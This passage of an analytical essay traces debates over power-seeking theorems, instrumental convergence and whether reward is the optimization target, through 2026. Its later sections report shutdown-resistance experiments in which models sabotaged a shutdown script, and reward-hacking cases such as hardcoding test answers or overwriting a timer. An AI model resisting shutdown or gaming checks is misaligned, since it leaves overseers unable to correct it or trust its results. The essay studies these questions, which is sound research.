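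The DQN case is good evidence that some ability to explore is necessary, because rewards an agent never encounters cannot redirect it, but it is much less clear whether that ability is enough. A training method might teach agents every task its developers set and still leave them strongly averse to certain outcomes whatever the reward, in which case the swaps towards those outcomes would fail.

### Goals that fit the training data

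In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar accept that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward, and that training does not pick goals at random from every possible reward function. They assume instead that the agent learns some goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. They call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set, and suppose that training is equally likely to pick any goal in it.

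They illustrate the idea with CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. So the agent's training behaviour fit two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In their theorem, a trained agent reaches an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on. It can't reach any state from training from there, so shuffling the rewards of the states ahead leaves the goal compatible with training. All rewards are zero or positive. If the agent shuts down, it receives a reward r once. If it carries on, it can repeatedly visit some other state with reward q, and the total discounted reward from those visits is V times q, where V is greater than 1.

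Ignoring ties, shutdown can be optimal only if r is greater than Vq. If the two rewards are swapped, returning to the other state is worth Vr and shutdown is worth only q, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. If n states can be swapped with shutdown in this way, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding it, which is at least 90% for nine states.

The result depends heavily on how the model treats shutdown. In the earlier theorems, a shutdown state could give its reward at every step forever, but here it gives its reward once, while other states give theirs repeatedly. This difference favours continuing as long as no reward is negative. If every state ahead, including shutdown, gave a reward of −1, the best choice would be to shut down immediately and receive the −1 only once.

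The random choice of goal is an even stronger assumption. The CoinRun agent carried over a simple habit of running to the end, rather than attaching arbitrary values to the new levels. An agent that had learned to accept shutdown in familiar settings might also accept it in new ones. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice, the non-negative rewards and the complete break from training states among their simplifying assumptions, and ask for work that relaxes them or estimates how likely they are to hold.

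Thorstad's objection about weighting applies here too, since someone must still argue that training treats the shuffled goals as equally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists the theorem among earlier results and cautions that results that rely on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to the instrumental convergence thesis.

### Tests on real systems

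No one appears to have published results in 2025 or 2026 from the test Turner proposed, which was to train many agents on relabelled rewards and compare their behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises where researchers have proved or measured power-seeking so far. Besides the theorems, it cites POWERplay, a 2022 toolkit from Gladstone AI that measures incentives to seek power in small grid worlds. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

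*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) provides the closest recent measurement. The researchers trained language models on synthetic documents to give them one of two opposing beliefs about what a grader prefers, then measured how their behaviour differed. On these tests, models trained with reinforcement learning but without safety training tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. This tendency grew on some coding and alignment tasks over the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model.

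This experiment redirects an existing model by changing its beliefs, whereas Turner's criterion concerns the effect of changing the reward and training again. A model that does whatever it believes the grader will score highly is easy to redirect, which makes retargetability more plausible for systems of this kind. To test the criterion, researchers would also need to measure whether training can steer a model towards outcomes that require power as easily as towards outcomes that do not.

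## 2022 to 2026: what Turner took back, what Turner kept, and how others replied

Turner finished his doctorate in mid-2022 and published a retrospective that began with his mistakes. One was that he often chose comfortable problems with clear boundaries, where proving another theorem felt good whether or not it helped with alignment. He wished he had stopped working much earlier on both power-seeking and an older project on penalising AI systems for large side effects. He didn't yet say that anything was wrong with the theorems. He was still proud of both power-seeking papers, and no longer found instrumental convergence mysterious, as he had in 2019.

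Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, who later co-wrote the theorem about goals that fit the training data, asked why Turner regretted the work. Turner replied that it didn't sound realistic that someone would look back and say alignment might not have been solved without this research on power-seeking. Krakovna found that plausible, since others might build on the theorems to design systems without power-seeking incentives. The work was also useful for persuasion. Krakovna had often sent the NeurIPS paper to DeepMind colleagues, especially those in reinforcement learning, because a formal paper suited them better than Omohundro's essay.

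Within weeks Turner had a reason to worry about that use. Reinforcement learning specialists usually describe reward as what an agent tries to maximise, and Turner had come to think this description was wrong.

### What reward does to a network

Turner dates his change of mind to 25 July 2022. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward itself above everything else. He also claims that a reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust a network, unlike a utility function, which ranks outcomes.

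The simplest policy-gradient algorithms, a family that adjusts a policy directly, work as follows. The agent acts, receives a reward, and changes each of its parameters θ by

change in θ = learning rate × reward × (slope of the log-probability of the action taken).

Suppose a robot picks up a piece of trash with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise ignores it. It starts at θ = 0, so p is 50%. When it picks up the trash, training increases θ by the learning rate times the reward times 1 − p. With a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and p to 62%. A reward of 2 would raise p to 73%, and a reward of 0 would leave it at 50%. The reward determines the size of the change, but the robot ends up with only a stronger tendency to pick up trash, not a representation of reward. Widely used algorithms such as PPO replace the raw reward with an estimate of how much better the action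 turned out than expected, but they change the policy in a similar way.

Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, which presumably concerned trash. If the robot later works out that the button changes its future behaviour, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about buttons.

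One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people mostly want other things.

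The argument has limits. Turner grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would maximise reward. In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. He had also not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of text about rewards.

The essay undermines the usual reading of the theorems about optimal policies. The theorems show what is best according to a reward function, so they describe a trained agent only if it adopts that function as its goal. But the essay still relies on instrumental convergence. Turner argues that an intelligent trash-collecting robot would refuse to press its own reward button, because doing so would change its goals and leave the trash uncollected. He applies the same reasoning to most goals an agent might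 learn. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds in a footnote that the robot might well want control of the button to protect its goals, which would be a way of seeking power without seeking reward.

The training criterion in the satisficer post also holds up better than the earlier theorems. The criterion is whether changing the reward changes what trained agents bring about, and it can be met even if no agent cares about reward. But the essay makes the criterion harder to verify. If an agent can learn to seek red objects when its trainers meant to reward reaching the goal, then changing the reward may not predictably change what the agent seeks.

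### The exchange with Richard Ngo

Richard Ngo had made a version of this point when Turner's theorems still covered only optimal agents. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. A highly intelligent planner with no goals would probably acquire strong instrumental goals if trained on a random reward function, but a randomly initialised network trained on the same function would probably get stuck early and never form anything resembling a goal.

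Turner agreed that the path of training matters, but Ngo thought it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Ngo argued that the optimal human, judged by reproductive fitness, would have the best possible arrangement of neurons and would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, so we can learn nothing from that ideal about how actual people behave.

Turner answered that researchers often use algorithms with proofs that they eventually converge to an optimal policy. He argued that anyone who thinks a design is dangerous at that limit but safe in practice should be able to explain why. He conceded in a footnote that the proofs cover methods that store a separate value for every state, which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo replied that almost none of this theory applies to neural networks, and that one can understand a system without knowing the optimal policy. As an example,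 Ngo said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft but could say confidently that AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game, would not take over the world.

Turner compared the theorems to the physicist's spherical cow, arguing that it is better to start with a sphere and then ask which differences from real cows matter than to refuse to model cows. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon altogether, and that an optimal policy for a table of states is a "cheat sheet" of right answers for every state, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. In Ngo's version of the analogy, the cow had infinite weight. The model seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill, but it actually predicted that the cow would collapse space around it and swallow the hill.

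Turner then tried to make his argument without assuming that agents are optimal. He noted that he could not predict Garry Kasparov's opening move, but could predict that Kasparov would not let him force checkmate in two moves. Similarly, he argued, if people can see that most goals are better served by avoiding shutdown, a superintelligent agent can see it too. He also sketched a definition of power based on how well a given learning algorithm does on average, rather than how well the best policy does. The satisficer post later moved away from optimality in the same way.

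In a last reply, Ngo raised a problem that this route does not avoid. Instrumental convergence concerns how an agent pursues its learned goals after training, and the goals that networks learn may look very different from the space of reward functions. If networks readily learned to follow rules but rarely learned to plan towards outcomes, for instance, agents trained on almost any reward function would perform well without seeking power. Turner accepted that this mattered but remained "highly skeptical" that the idealised theory made anyone reason worse.

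Turner later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and he had been "very wrong" to disagree. He wrote that not listening "was a serious error and made my work way less impactful." He still believed the theorems were interesting results about agents that plan using an internal utility function, but not about optimal policies for a training reward.

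### From disclaimers to thoughts of retraction

On 18 February 2023 Turner published a post about the second NeurIPS paper, which he wrote with Tadepalli. He had put it off, partly because he was more excited about shard theory. This view, which he and Pope had developed in 2022, describes a trained network as a collection of learned influences on behaviour, or shards, that activate in different situations. He also worried that another theorem about utility functions would encourage a picture of AI that he now thought subtly wrong.

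Turner still defended the second paper. He thought it was informative about decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds a plan produces. He said the first paper made the mistake about reward "super strongly", while the second made it less strongly because it discussed utility functions and learned policies, and because he had revised it after changing his mind. He had also added disclaimers to the first paper. He wrote that the second "has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes", and he directed readers to the satisficer post for the intuitions behind it.

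Three months later, on 16 May 2023, Turner put a warning at the top of the 2019 post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He was again kinder to the second paper, saying that it moved away from optimal policies and handled reward functions more realistically.

Turner no longer makes this distinction in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, which he posted in March 2024. He writes that the idea of AI systems as reward maximisers led him to misdirect "thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote, he calls himself something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers on them, and names both NeurIPS papers.

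The post mainly criticises a different counting argument, about AI systems that behave well in training while secretly pursuing other aims. The argument is that training will probably produce such a system because many different secret aims are compatible with good behaviour in training. Turner quotes a reply by Pope and Nora Belrose, who apply the same reasoning to a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. A small training set includes very few of the hundred million possible pairs of numbers, and almost none of the functions that fit it get even half of the remaining sums right. Counting functions would therefore suggest that the network will fail on new sums, but real networks learn to add.

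The example tells equally against using an orbit count to predict what training will produce, though it leaves the theorems themselves untouched.

In October 2024 Turner described feeling stuck. He was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but both papers treated reward as the agent's goal without saying so. He sometimes fantasised about retracting "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" so that it would stop misleading people into thinking optimal policies were useful for forecasting what reinforcement learning produces. His website has a public list of his mistakes, which includes the years he spent on theorems about agents that were either optimal or trained with a "good enough" algorithm.

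None of these statements withdraws the satisficer post by name. The 2024 footnote comes closest, because the second paper contains the general form of the post's argument and Turner calls that paper irrelevant too. But he meant irrelevant to predicting the results of training. The post's results about satisficers and other planners assume that the agent has a utility function and chooses by it, and Turner's note to Ngo endorses the theorems for agents of roughly that kind. The later criticism applies most to the post's closing step, which goes from a count of reward functions to an expectation about trained policies.

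### Does training still aim at reward?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, made the most detailed objection to the 2024 post. Turner had criticised Nick Bostrom for writing that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximise reward. Kosoy replied that Bostrom had in mind agents that keep learning as they act and aim for long-term results. Kosoy also argued that language models lightly trained on human ratings are a poor test of that worry, and that AI developers had already moved on to reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning.

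Kosoy mainly argued that people design these algorithms to maximise reward, even if nobody can prove that deep learning achieves this. If a system would be dangerous when training worked perfectly, imperfect training is unlikely to make it safe while leaving it highly capable.

The robot example shows why both sides can appeal to the same equation. The robot picks up the trash with probability p, and a reward of 1 then changes θ by 1 − p, so the average change is p(1 − p). The average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is also p(1 − p). Each update is only a scaled nudge towards the last action, as Turner says, but on average the updates increase expected reward, as Kosoy's argument requires. Neither fact establishes what goals a large network will develop during training.

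Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Kosoy had taken the point too far. In his example, an AI could get the maximum reward by hacking its own memory, through a sequence of actions it would never find by chance. The AI might understand this and still avoid the hack, much as Byrnes avoids cocaine, so training would never reinforce it. Its failure to learn the reward would then cancel out a flaw in the reward. Kosoy replied that ruling out one specific disaster doesn't help select the specific good outcome people want. Byrnes claimed only that such arguments deserve consideration, and he seems right about that.

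Kosoy also defended counting as a way to express ignorance. Kosoy argued that deep learning generalises well because researchers spent decades selecting methods that do, so its success at addition does not show that counting was a bad starting point for an unknown method. In Kosoy's view, that success offers only limited reassurance about alignment. This is a fair defence of caution, but it cannot support the huge ratios in the power-seeking theorems. Someone who gave equal weight to every possible addition function would learn nothing about new sums from any number of old ones. Kosoy acknowledges that the result depends on how one weights the possibilities, and a preference for simple functions already makes generalisation much more likely.

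Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked Turner about a case the 2024 post had left out, in which developers might train a powerful system for a very long time on tasks scored by their results, until it learned to pursue goals across many situations. Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", since people who train for agency may well get it, though he didn't think it led to disaster by default. He had been optimistic about language models with light further training, and developers have since moved towards the kind of training Greenblatt described.

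### The forecast and the evidence from 2025 and 2026

In the satisficer post, Turner expected that agents trained in simulated or physical bodies in 2021 would not try to survive for instrumental reasons, because their training could not find, or generalise to, situations where they had much power. He wrote that people should worry about instrumental subgoals in practice once that began to change.

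In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research looked for such behaviour directly. They gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. The models could edit the shutdown script. In an early set of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script seven times, although it had been asked to allow the shutdown. In later tests with more models and differently worded prompts, the highest sabotage rate was 97%.

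Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind, in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suggested a more mundane explanation. The prompt told the models to finish the problems and also to accept shutdown, without saying which came first. When the two researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the models they tested, including o3, complied. On this account, the models had resisted shutdown because it would have kept them from finishing the task. That is still instrumental behaviour of a sort, but it is very different from a settled drive to survive.

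The forecast was right that the behaviour would appear as systems became more capable, but it appeared by a different route. Turner had imagined agents exploring a world until they reached its high-power regions, and in 2024 he said he had once expected advanced AI to come through robotics and deep reinforcement learning. A language model, however, can have learned what a shutdown script is before reinforcement learning begins.

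That change also weakened one of Turner's arguments about reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (December 2025), he withdrew the claim that agents start out knowing nothing about reward and so would learn other goals first. Language models do know about reward, so training can reinforce thoughts of it from the beginning. They may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems want reward. Turner now considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

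His main argument in that post is that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours: gaming the specification, as when an AI writes the expected answers to a test into its code instead of solving the problem, and optimising reward, as when an AI tampers with the reward signal for its own sake. Turner thought nearly all the observed cases were of the first kind. He pointed to an Anthropic experiment that led Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. A commenter raised a case that is harder to classify, in which an AI told to make a program run faster overwrote the timer. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) instead distinguishes two things that can occur independently: training that reinforces bad behaviour because it scores well, and models that cheat on a task described in their instructions.

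Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If AI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation, mainly to find out how the evaluators would score them, that would count against the expectation that trained agents care only about the task in front of them. It would not meet Turner's definition, because an agent might study the scoring either to get a high score or to learn what the task requires. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends the concern about reward-seeking to a wider family of motives, and its author thinks much of the danger from such systems would come through routes other than a direct takeover.

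Such a break-in would fit the older idea of instrumental convergence, since the agents would be gaining access to systems as a means to something else. It would be much weaker evidence of retargetability, unless someone also retrained the agents on a relabelled reward. If the agents had learned to do whatever the scorer rewarded, a different reward might have trained them to stay out. But they would behave just as badly in this one case if they would have learned to break into systems under any reward. The Palisade results have the same limitation, because the researchers varied the models' prompts but not the rewards used in training.
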